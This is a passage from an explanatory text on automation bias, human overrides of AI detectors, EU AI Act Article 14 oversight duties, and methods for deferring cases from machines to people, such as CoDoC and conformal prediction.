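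### Evolv and the evidence for accuracy claims

Cameras cannot find a gun in a backpack, so some schools also use scanners at the entrance. Evolv Technologies says its scanner uses AI to find concealed weapons without making students empty their pockets. In November 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission accused the company of making false claims about how well its scanners detect weapons and ignore harmless items. According to Inside Global Tech, these included claims that the scanners were more accurate and cost-effective than metal detectors.

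The case ended in a proposed settlement, so the allegations never went to trial. The order would ban Evolv from making unsupported claims about detecting weapons and require it to let certain schools cancel their contracts. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) describes the first count as covering both false and unsubstantiated claims. The difference matters to a buyer because an unsubstantiated claim might be true even though the seller lacks the evidence to show it.

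In October 2022, a student stabbed another at a high school in Utica, New York. The victim's lawyers say the school's Evolv scanner failed to detect the large knife, according to Louisville Public Media (2023). PYMNTS's *FTC* describes how officials at one school responded to an incident by raising the scanner's sensitivity, which produced a 50% false-alarm rate. Even if the scanner caught every weapon at that setting, an alarm would have a likelihood ratio of only 2.

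Baltimore City, a separate district from Baltimore County, has published figures on its scanners. They process 14,000 entries each morning at 27 high schools, and about 30% set off an alert, CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools* reports. That is 4,200 alerts a day, or about 756,000 in a 180-day school year, nearly all caused by things like laptops and drink containers. The scanners found no weapons in one school year and a single BB gun the next. Each false alarm is much less serious than at Kenwood, because it normally leads to a bag check.

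The district's chief of staff suggested that the scanners were deterring students from bringing weapons. They may be, but they would also have found none if students had never brought any, or if the scanners had missed them. A district can partly separate these explanations by sending staff through with test weapons and counting how many the scanner detects. Education Week (2023) describes an informal test by another school district, which warned officials in Charlotte-Mecklenburg, North Carolina, that it had got a Glock handgun through an Evolv scanner undetected. Charlotte-Mecklenburg's own scanners had found four firearms on students. Neither report gives a hit rate, because the first omits the number of attempts and the second cannot include guns that the scanners missed.

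Gun-detecting cameras need the same kind of external validation. Omnilert offers an online demonstration in which people hold a real or realistic toy gun up to a webcam, but a gun held there is much easier to detect than a handgun across a dark car park. After telling the police, a district could have staff carry replicas past its own cameras after hours, varying the distance, light and angle. It could also send a test alert, cancel it, and count how many recipients still try to call the police.

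## Experiments on people, machines and the two together

The safety staff were right to cancel the Kenwood alert, but one case cannot show whether people usually improve on a detector's answers. To find out, researchers have to give the same cases to people alone, to the machine alone, and to people who can see the machine's answer. Most of these experiments use learned classifiers, but in some the experimenters scripted the machine's advice, including its mistakes.

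The oldest evidence, such as the studies that Grove and Meehl counted, compares only experts and formulas. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) found in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* that the formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Unlike those experts, an operator with an alarm can use the machine's answer as well as their own judgement. In principle they should never do worse than the machine, since they could always follow it.

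### Better than whom?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, tested this on 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together, which gave 370 comparisons. The experiments scored performance in different ways, so the researchers converted every difference to a common unit, Hedges' *g*:

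*g* = (average score of the combination − average score of the comparison group) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

The analysis also included a slight correction for small samples. People working with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. But the combination scored 0.23 standard deviations lower than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (0.07 to 0.39).

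One experiment shows why it is wrong to judge people assisted by AI only against people working alone. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. A vendor could truthfully advertise a gain of 14 percentage points, but using the AI alone would have raised accuracy by another four. Almost any adviser more accurate than the person will pass this test, as long as the person sometimes takes its advice.

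Comparing the combination with the AI alone measures what the person contributes:

accuracy together = accuracy of the AI alone + good overrides − bad overrides

A good override here is a case where the AI was wrong and the final answer was right, and a bad one is the reverse. With the hotel reviews, bad overrides outnumbered good ones by four in every 100 cases. The same researchers used the same design with pictures of birds, and people alone scored 81%, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. In every 100 cases, good overrides outnumbered bad ones by 17, so people must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors.

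This pattern held across the experiments. The combination beat both people and the AI by 0.46 when people alone were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. If so, an operator's overrides will become less useful as detectors improve, unless the operator has information that the detector lacks.

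Detection also has a fixed set of possible answers, and on tasks of that kind people and machines together scored 0.27 below the better of the two alone. On tasks such as writing or drawing, they scored 0.19 above it, though that gain could be due to chance.

These averages are a poor guide to any particular system, because results varied enormously between experiments. The comparison is also slightly biased against combinations, because when two measured scores are close, the higher one tends to be the one that benefited from luck. This bias is unlikely to explain a gap as large as 0.54. A bigger limitation, which Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge, is that many of the experiments measured only overall accuracy, which gives a person no extra credit for preventing rare but very serious errors.

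In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments divided the task between people and the AI in advance. Those combinations did slightly better than people or the AI alone, but three experiments are too few to establish a benefit.

The same team repeated the exercise for generative AI, which produces text or images, in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). They used AI agents to find and read the studies, and by October 2026 the agents had extracted 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People and AI together again did better than people alone (a gain of 0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (a loss of 0.35). Only 171 of the comparisons included a measurement of the AI alone, so most of this research still cannot show whether the person helped. The agents may have misread some papers,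 and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

The MASAI mammography trial also had no AI-only group. It compared radiologists with and without AI, so it does not show how much the radiologists improved on the software.

### Errors caused by a faulty aid

In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment on what happens when a usually reliable aid fails. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, gives the details. Eighty students performed a simplified flying task in which they kept a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. Over eight trials, they had to press a button in response to 100 events. Half the students had an aid that told them when to respond. The experimenters had programmed it to stay silent at six events and to give a false instruction at six others. They told the students that the aid could fail but that the gauges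 and map were always right.

| What the aid did | Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the right prompt | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Stayed silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a false prompt | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| Total | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

When the aid gave no alert, students who had it missed 41% of events, compared with 3% for students who had only the instruments. They also followed 65% of its false instructions, although they could have caught these by glancing at the gauges or map. On average they guessed that the aid was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so overrating the aid does not explain their behavior.

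Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) presented the experiment as a warning about computers in the cockpit and left out the bottom row of the table. The aid raised the total score by five events in 100, because its help with ordinary events outweighed the errors it caused. If students had relied just as heavily on a less reliable aid, the benefit would have disappeared once the aid failed at about one event in five.

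The students added little to the aid's accuracy. Someone who always followed the aid would have been right 88 times, and the students who used it were right 88.7 times. Someone who always checked the instruments could have been right 100 times.

Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system falsely announced an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Virtually all the pilots shut down an engine anyway, yet they wrote afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

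Skitka then tested possible remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Adding a second person made no difference to either kind of error. Telling students that they must verify every instruction, or adding the word "verify" to each one, made no difference either. Students who were taught about automation bias obeyed 2.6 of the six false instructions, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training. This teaching did not reduce the number of events they missed when the aid gave no alert.

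### Identifying aircraft with AI advice

The crews of Vincennes and Gettysburg had to identify aircraft under time pressure. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave a much simpler version of that task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they classified ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each and part of the picture hidden.

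In eight of the nine experimental conditions, participants then received a suggestion and could change their answer. The suggestion came from an AI or a human analyst, and the source was described as either extensively tested or still in testing. In each round, the condition and whether the suggestion was right were both random.

People changed their answers after 23% of suggestions. When the advice came from an AI, the rate depended on how much they knew about AI and had used it. It was an estimated 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge are overconfident. They suggest that beginners distrust AI, people with some experience trust it too much, and experts know its limits. The estimate for experts is based on few people, since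 only 25 participants answered both questions about AI correctly.

The curve is also a better measure of willingness to take advice than of automation bias, because changing an answer is not necessarily a mistake. Half of the suggestions were right, and participants averaged only 53% in the practice rounds, barely better than guessing between two options. Someone who is guessing will do no worse on average by following advice that is right half the time.

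In a follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) examined responses to good and bad AI advice separately. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. When the AI was wrong in the easier rounds, cadets had an estimated 8% chance of following it, compared with 18% for civilians, after adjustment for practice scores and background in AI. Background in AI did not itself predict who would follow wrong advice.

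Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the difference, but cannot prove it. The cadets were volunteers, and they took the test in 2025, three years after the civilians, when chatbots had become widespread. They were also much better at the task, getting 77% correct in practice against the civilians' 52%. Adjusting for practice scores may not fully remove that advantage.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and interprets this as distrust of algorithms. The number of trials suggests a simpler explanation. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four rounds out of nine, there should be about 524 trials with advice, close to the 516 the paper counts. The count must therefore include trials where the cadet's first answer was already correct and the advice agreed with it, so that keeping the answer did not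 mean rejecting the advice.

Cadets in the experiment changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser was described as "extensively tested", even though tested advisers were right no more often than untested ones. Operators who rely on a vendor's description of its testing also risk trusting a system more than its accuracy justifies.

### Overrides in child welfare and bail decisions

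Real decisions provide better evidence for human judgement. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. They know what the caller said and can look up hundreds of items in official records about the family. A learned tool condenses the records into one risk score, and the county strongly encourages staff to investigate the highest-scoring cases.

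For a time, a technical fault fed the tool wrong values for some of these items, so staff saw scores that were too high or too low. The researchers later calculated the correct scores and found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. According to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, staff used their experience and outside information to send some low-scoring cases for investigation.

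The screeners could do this because they had information from the call itself, which the tool did not use. Skitka's students also had independent instruments, but they had to watch them while steering, and they could easily avoid that effort by relying on a prompt. The screeners' job was to consider each case. Their behaviour shows that people can detect a machine's errors at work, but not that their overrides made children safer, because the researchers judged the scores against a corrected version of the same tool.

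Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, examined American bail decisions in which an algorithm recommends whether to release a defendant before trial. When judges overrode the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it would have done, and most of their overrides were no better than random choices. The other 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

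These results fit Grove and Meehl's claim that departing from a formula does not generally help, but a few judges did improve accuracy by overriding the algorithm. They were more likely to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked, as in Meehl's broken-leg example, and less likely to overreact to striking events. Banning overrides would therefore make most judges' decisions more accurate but make those few judges' decisions less accurate. With enough past cases, a court could instead measure how each judge's overrides affect accuracy and restrict those that do harm.

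### Explanations and confidence displays

Designers often try to improve overrides by showing why the machine reached its answer or how confident it is. In their 2024 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither made a significant difference on average. Their 2026 update linked explanations to larger gains over people working alone, but could not establish that the explanations caused the larger gains.

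An experiment on cyber-attacks against drones shows how an explanation can both help and harm. In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026) recruited 57 people with some experience of AI. Each person reviewed 20 alerts from a learned intrusion detector, which was right about 14 and wrong about six. One group saw only the detector's verdict. A second could explore a dashboard that showed, for example, the measurements that had most influenced the verdict. The third could ask a chatbot for the same information.

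| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |
| Agreement with the detector | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Changed a wrong first answer when the detector was right | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Kept a correct first answer when the detector was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |

Both kinds of explanation improved accuracy, but they also made people much more likely to abandon a correct judgement. Accuracy still rose because the detector was right more often than wrong. On a set of alerts where it was mostly wrong, the same tendency to agree with it would have lowered accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the chatbot's fluent answers made it easier to accept a verdict without checking the data.

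The detector alone classified about 70% of these alerts correctly. People who saw only its verdict did worse, and people with the chatbot did about as well as the detector. The dashboard group was four points ahead, but with about 19 people in each group, that difference could be due to chance. The participants were also not working security analysts.

The researchers had deliberately chosen alerts on which the detector's stated confidence was no guide to whether it was right. With a calibrated detector, a confidence figure should tell operators which verdicts to check. They could still misuse it if they do not consider the cost of each error. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, write the threshold for investigating a security alert as a probability:

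threshold = cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a missed attack is ten times as harmful as a needless investigation, an alert is worth investigating when its chance of being real is above 1 ÷ 11, or about 9%. An analyst who sees "12%" may well close the alert, even though closing it has an expected harm of 0.12 × 10 = 1.2, against 0.88 for investigating it.

Chowdhury and Tanvir propose showing analysts a recommendation based on this threshold beside the calibrated probability, and escalating alerts when the probability is close to 50%. This greatly reduced the cost of errors in their simulation, but no analysts took part. The simulation assumed that people would escalate only above 70% when shown an uncalibrated score, and would follow the recommendation when shown one. It therefore shows how a badly placed threshold can increase the cost of errors, but doesn't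 test how people would respond to the display.

Another approach is to withhold the machine's verdict so that users can't accept it by reflex. The assistant in *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) picks out the most relevant data about a security alert and shows evidence for and against each type of attack, without recommending an answer. In a test with 13 non-experts, classification accuracy improved by 21.1% and the time per alert fell by 24%. The assistant learned which data to show from simulated analysts, so the test needs repeating with professionals, and with enough misleading evidence to show whether people still notice the machine's mistakes.

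### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. For most uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes.

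Most of the duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed fields such as employment and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

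Article 14 is based on the assumption that people will make a system safer if they can override it and know about automation bias. The child-welfare study supports the part about overriding, since staff needed that power to resist the faulty scores. The bail study shows that many people use it badly. A provider could therefore give overseers everything Article 14 lists and still end up with a less accurate system.

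Some experimental evidence also supports teaching people about automation bias. It was the only remedy that worked in Skitka's second experiment, but students who had learned about the bias still followed 43% of the false instructions. Longer professional training might achieve more; the West Point results suggest this but don't prove it. The teaching had no effect on missed events, which is more worrying for detection systems because an overseer can notice a miss only by watching independently.

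Skitka's results for pairs also give reason to doubt that a second person adds much protection. However, the two people in each pair sat together and shared one task, and one of them also did arithmetic. If two people examine a face separately, without knowing each other's answer, their errors should be more independent, unless the machine's suggested match sways both of them.

Human oversight has purposes besides accuracy, including accountability and the chance to contest a decision. When the aim is to prevent errors, a provider can test oversight by giving overseers realistic cases, including known false alarms and misses, and comparing their decisions with the system's output. The provider would then count the good and bad overrides, weighting each by the harm at stake. Article 14 does not explicitly require this comparison, but without it, a provider would find it hard to show that oversight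 is effective.

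## Software that decides when to hand a case to a person

In most of those experiments, people saw every case along with the machine's answer, and some of them changed right answers to wrong ones. Software can instead decide the cases on which the machine has the better record and hand the rest to a person. Engineers call this deferral. Few experiments have divided the work this way, so most of the evidence comes from calculations on old records.

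### When a machine should abstain

The mathematics of when a machine should abstain began with character recognition. Chow (1957) assigned a weight to each kind of error, correct answer and refusal to answer, and looked for the best overall design. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives a general form of Chow's rule, under which a machine abstains when the expected loss from its best answer is at least as large as the loss from abstaining. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), an error has a loss of 1 and abstaining has a loss of 0.2, so the machine should answer "yes" when the probability of "yes" is above 80%, answer "no" when it is below 20%, and abstain in between.

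When a threat is rare, a miss and a false alarm cause unequal losses, which shifts the range of probabilities in which the software should abstain. Suppose the loss is 100 for a miss, 5 for a false alarm and 2 for abstaining and handing the case to a person. If *p* is the probability of a threat, staying silent has an expected loss of 100*p* and raising an alarm has one of 5(1 − *p*). Both exceed 2 when *p* is between 2% and 60%, so the software should abstain in that range.

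All this assumes that the probabilities are correct. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) warns that Chow's rule is inappropriate when a program estimates its confidence from data, as learned detectors do. A machine that reports 99.9% certainty when it is wrong, as the radar at Thule did in 1960, will not abstain.

### Allowing for the person's errors

Chow's rule also charges the same price for every abstention, no matter who takes over. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, give the example of a program that is bad at recognizing melanomas without pigment. It seems sensible for the program to pass these cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the program should answer despite its doubts. They call their alternative learning to defer. The machine hands over a case when

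machine's expected loss > person's expected loss + cost of asking

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that if all errors are equally bad and asking the person has no downside, the best possible rule is to hand over a case when the person is more likely than the machine to be right.

The table applies the rule with the same losses as before for a miss (100) and a false alarm (5), plus a loss of 1 for asking. Doctor A catches 80% of diseased patients and raises a false alarm for 10% of healthy ones. Doctor B catches 50% and raises a false alarm for 20%. When the probability of disease is 3%, the machine's best choice if it decides alone is to stay silent, with an expected loss of 0.03 × 100 = 3. Doctor A's expected loss is 0.03 × 0.2 × 100 for misses plus 0.97 × 0.1 × 5 for false alarms, or 1.09, and adding the loss for asking makes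 it 2.09.

| Probability of disease | Machine's best answer | Machine's expected loss | Doctor A, with cost of asking | Doctor B, with cost of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Silence | 1.00 | 1.70 | 2.49 |
| 3% | Silence | 3.00 | 2.09 | 3.47 |
| 5% | Alarm | 4.75 | 2.48 | 4.45 |
| 10% | Alarm | 4.50 | 3.45 | 6.90 |
| 20% | Alarm | 4.00 | 5.40 | 11.80 |

The machine should hand the case to Doctor A when the probability is between about 1.9% and 14.3%, but to Doctor B only when it is between 3.9% and 5.6%. Chow's rule, with its fixed penalty of 2, would hand the 20% case to either doctor and make the result worse. The example is simplified, because real doctors also tend to do worse on cases with some scores than with others.

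Mozannar and Sontag train such a system by adding "ask the expert" to the answers a neural network can give. For each example, training rewards the network for choosing the true answer, and also for choosing "ask the expert" if the expert got that example right. The network therefore learns to answer and to defer at the same time. This can work better than training a detector first and adding a deferral rule later, because a small network can use its limited capacity on the cases that the expert gets wrong.

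### How CoDoC learns whom to trust

Hospitals usually can't retrain the detectors they buy. CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), from Google and its sister laboratory DeepMind, works around this by using only the detector's score. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, which Nature Medicine published in final form in 2023. It learns in four steps:

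1. The builders collect past cases. For each they need the detector's score from 0 to 1, the clinician's opinion, and the true outcome from a biopsy or laboratory test.
2. They separate patients who had the disease from those who did not. In each group, they estimate how common each score is and how often clinicians were right at that score.
3. They compare clinicians with the detector at each score.
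4. They mark the ranges of scores where clinicians do better. New cases with those scores go to a clinician, and the detector decides the rest.

The comparison in the third step comes down to one number for each score *z*:

advantage(*z*) = λ × *f*₁ × (*h*₁ − *m*₁) + (1 − λ) × *f*₀ × (*h*₀ − *m*₀)

The subscript 1 stands for patients with the disease and 0 for those without. In each group, *f* is how common the score is, *h* is the share of cases at that score that clinicians got right, and *m* is 1 if the detector's answer at that score is right and 0 if wrong. The builders choose λ, between 0 and 1, to set how much catching disease matters compared with avoiding false alarms. A positive total favours the clinician.

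Suppose that λ is 0.5 and that the detector classifies patients as healthy in a range of scores containing 10% of diseased patients and 2% of healthy ones. Clinicians correctly identify 70% of diseased patients and 90% of healthy ones. The advantage of deferring to a clinician is 0.5 × 0.10 × 0.7 − 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.034, so these cases go to a clinician. In a lower range containing 1% of diseased patients and 60% of healthy ones, the same calculation gives −0.027, so the detector's classification stands.

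These estimates are unstable when few patients have the disease, since one cancer that a doctor happened to catch could create its own hand-over range. CoDoC therefore averages over neighbouring scores and uses a separate set of cases to choose how much to smooth. An older method tried many pairs of cut-offs and kept the best, but in a small data set many pairs do equally well. The two methods gave nearly identical results on large data sets, and CoDoC did better on a small one.

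### Results on mammograms and chest X-rays

Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on old records not used in its training. The British test set covered 25,856 women, 414 of whom had a confirmed cancer within 39 months. The tuberculosis data came from 23,954 people at three screening centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh, where radiologists and five commercial detectors had judged who needed a laboratory test. Half of these people were in the test set. Each cell below gives the hit rate, then the false-alarm rate.

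| Test | With CoDoC | Clinicians alone | Detector alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| British mammograms, deferring to two readers | 68.3%, 3.1% | 67.6%, 3.9% | 64.9%, 6.1% |
| British mammograms, deferring to one reader | 72.6%, 8.2% | 62.7%, 7.2% | 64.9%, 6.1% |
| American mammograms, another developer's detector | 96.7%, 9.1% | 96.7%, 15.5% | 86.7%, 30.0% |
| Tuberculosis, manufacturer 3 | 89.2%, 32.3% | 89.4%, 37.6% | 89.7%, 37.3% |
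| Tuberculosis, manufacturer 5 | 91.8%, 28.3% | 89.4%, 37.6% | 92.8%, 30.9% |

The first row shows the strongest result. CoDoC matched the hit rate of two readers with fewer false alarms and reduced human readings per examination from 2.1 to 0.7. Dvijotham and colleagues report a 25% fall in false alarms, though the rates in their table imply about 21%.

The comparison with the detector alone, in the second row, is less clear-cut. CoDoC raised the hit rate by 7.7 percentage points, and the paper counts its false-alarm rate as no worse because the test allowed a difference of up to five points. For every thousand women screened, CoDoC would find about one more cancer and raise about 21 more false alarms.

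The high hit rates in the American row are based on only about 30 cancers, all confirmed by a biopsy within 120 days of the mammogram. Women whom the radiologist had cleared would seldom have had a biopsy so soon, so the data probably leave out most of the cancers that radiologists missed.

CoDoC cut false alarms for three of the five tuberculosis detectors without a significant loss of hits. It brought no significant gain for the two most accurate, including manufacturer 5's, where the rates of hits and false alarms both fell slightly. To find out whether a better rule could have helped, the team tried up to ten separate hand-over ranges and fitted them directly to the test cases, which is normally improper. Even this brought almost no gain. Deferral by score works only if people do better than the machine at some scores, and there were very few such scores for these detectors. A hospital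 can run the same check on its own records before it sets up a deferral system.

Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023) state in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* that none of the research took place in a working clinic. The clinicians in the records read an ordinary mix of cases and did not know that a machine had singled any of them out. A clinician who receives only doubtful images may call more of them suspicious, and their error rates would then differ from those CoDoC learned. A detector can also be less accurate at a new hospital. At one American screening centre new to the detector, CoDoC still improved on both the detector and the radiologists after the team tuned CoDoC on local examinations. The full tuning set had 8,783 examinations, but the team reports that 40 cases were enough for an improvement.

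CoDoC also treats all cases with the same score alike, so it can't distinguish an ambiguous image from an unusual one. Sarah Verboom's team in the Netherlands used a detector that gives its uncertainty separately from the probability of cancer. According to RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation*, the team set cut-offs on half of 41,469 past examinations and tested them on the other half. The detector alone decided the 38% of examinations where its uncertainty was low, and two radiologists read the rest. This gave the software a bigger role than in MASAI, where the score determined only how many radiologists would read. The hybrid approach detected 6.6 cancers per thousand examinations, compared with 6.7 for ordinary double reading, and recalls hardly changed. But 19% of the women recalled would have been recalled by the machine alone, and Verboom notes that most women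 want at least one radiologist to read their mammogram.

### People who tire and queues that grow

Most deferral methods treat a person's error rate as fixed. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists in which the share of healthy cases they judged correctly fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. Its system tracks whether the expert's recent answers were right and hands over fewer cases when accuracy drops. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that people improve as they warm up and then tire with each case they receive. Its system plans ahead to save the person's attention for the cases that need it most.

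Both methods were more accurate than earlier ones in tests, but the tests used simulated people. The methods also require different information. Mou's system needs prompt feedback on whether the expert was right, which it can get only for the cases it handed over. A cancer screening programme may wait years for that feedback.

The penalty for asking an expert also varies. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a system whose experts have a queue, so each new question delays the others. If a queue raised the penalty for asking Doctor A from 1 to 3, the machine in the worked example should consult her only between 4.3% and 6.1%, and would have to decide many cases that she would normally see.

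### Sets of answers with a guarantee

To decide when to hand a case to a person, software needs a reliable measure of uncertainty, but a detector's own probabilities may be badly calibrated. Conformal prediction offers a guarantee that holds even if they are. It gives a set of possible answers rather than just one, and the set will contain the true answer in, for example, at least 90% of cases.

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains the procedure. The builder sets aside cases with known answers that the detector did not train on. For each case, the builder subtracts from 1 the probability that the detector gave to the true answer, so the result is large when the detector was badly wrong. With 99 such cases and a target of 90%, the cut-off is the 90th smallest result. If that is 0.7, the set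 for a new case includes every answer to which the detector gives a probability of at least 0.3. An image rated 95% "no gun" gets a single answer. An image rated 60% "gun" and 40% "no gun" gets both answers, and the system can pass that image to a person.

The guarantee comes from ranking the 100 cases by their numbers. If the new case comes from the same source as the other 99, its number is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places, so there is a 90% chance that it is among the lowest 90 and that the set includes the true answer. A poor detector also meets the guarantee, but its sets are too large to be much use.

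The 90% is an average over all cases, so it guarantees little about rare threats. If one image in 1,000 shows a gun, a system that always answered "no gun" would be right 99.9% of the time and miss every gun. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) explains why no method can give a useful guarantee of this kind for each case without further assumptions about the data, and warns that whole subgroups of patients may get inaccurate predictions. In an example from *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026), a system reaches 90% by covering every familiar kind of case and failing on the unfamiliar ones.

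A builder can set a separate cut-off using only real threats, so that the guarantee applies to them. But by the same argument about ranks, a 99% guarantee then requires at least 99 real examples. If there are fewer, and for a nuclear attack there are none, the system has to include "threat" in every set, so every case goes to a person.

The argument also fails if new cases come from a different source. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) tested prediction models on data from the COVID-19 period. Their sets contained the true answer in 84–100% of validation cases, but in only 12–100% of cases in the later data. Eniolade (2026), in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, trained five models on records from an Indian hospital to detect kidney disease, then tested them on 97 patients in Boston. The share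 of sets containing the true answer fell from 80–98% to 21–25%. The test was unusually harsh because seven of the 24 inputs were missing for the Boston patients. More than half of one model's sets were empty, which was a sign that something was wrong. But three of the other models still gave a single answer for more than 90% of patients, which would have looked normal to a doctor.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

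One response is to add a second program that checks whether an input resembles the training data. The simplest version treats low confidence from the detector as a sign that the input is unfamiliar. Other versions measure how far an image lies from the training images, using the features the network has learned. The builder computes this distance for a set of ordinary cases and picks a cut-off that, for example, only 1% of them exceed. The program then refers any image beyond the cut-off to a person.

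The cut-off controls how often the program flags ordinary cases, but not how many strange ones it catches. A network can assign high confidence to an image unlike any in its training data, so checking confidence alone will miss some strange cases. A distance check fails when a strange input looks ordinary in the features being measured. The sunlight that fooled the Soviet satellites in 1983 would probably have looked ordinary to such a check, because it resembled a missile's exhaust. The sun's position was unfamiliar, but a program can't flag that if it doesn't receive the position as input.

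When software hands unusual cases to a person, its builders can test it only on the kinds of unusual case they think of. It also has a base-rate problem. If it receives a million ordinary images a day and its cut-off flags 1% of them, it sends 10,000 ordinary images a day to a person.

### Giving the machine more context

All these methods estimate when the machine is likely to be wrong, but none gives it new facts about the situation. Petrov doubted his alarm because of such facts: it showed only a few missiles, the radar screens were blank and the system was new. Deferral by score would not have helped him much, because the warning system reported the attack with high confidence, and a program like CoDoC normally lets the machine decide when the score is high.

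The most direct remedy is to give the system such facts as inputs, along with the angle of the sun. Engineers could have written rules for them by hand, but a learned detector would have to work out their weights from examples. Since nobody has recorded a real nuclear attack, those examples would come from a simulator. If the simulated attacks always involved hundreds of missiles, the detector would learn to dismiss a warning of five, but only because of the simulator's assumption about Soviet or American plans. It could use the sun's angle only if someone had thought to include it.

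Designers can also state the prior probability of an attack openly and correct the detector's output for it:

corrected odds = reported odds × (real prior odds ÷ prior odds in the training data)

Suppose a detector trained on equal numbers of simulated attacks and quiet nights reports a 99.9% probability of attack, or odds of 999 to 1. If the real prior odds are 1 to 100,000, the corrected odds are about 1 to 100. If officials raise the prior to 1 in 1,000 because of a crisis, the same alarm means about even odds. The correction would have supplied the general scepticism that Petrov brought to the alarm, and officials could have debated the prior beforehand. But no data can settle what the prior should be, and in the autumn of 1983 Soviet leaders who feared a surprise attack might have set it far too high.

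A language model could draw on facts that nobody had turned into numbers. Given the satellites' repair records and the army's writings on nuclear war, it might have pointed out that the system often failed and that a real first strike would be expected to be massive. It could not have learned about the reflected sunlight from reports written before anyone understood that problem. It would also have read the intelligence reports behind the leaders' fears, and might have mistaken several reports repeating one source for independent confirmation. If the model gave a probability of attack, no one could check its calibration without real attacks to test it on. It would be safer to have the model list facts that the officer could check directly, such as which radars should be able to see the missiles by now, much as someone could check for the cast in Meehl's broken-leg example.

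None of these additions covers a fact that only the person on the spot can see. Mozannar and Sontag allow for experts with information the machine lacks, and their system can learn that such experts do better on certain kinds of case. But it can't detect when an expert has noticed something decisive about a particular case. People therefore need a way to step in on cases the machine has not handed over.

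### Losing practice

An objection to deferral is that it weakens the human skill it relies on. If software handles the routine cases, people see only the hard and rare ones. They get less practice, lose their sense of what a normal case looks like, and may be at their worst when the software hands them a case.

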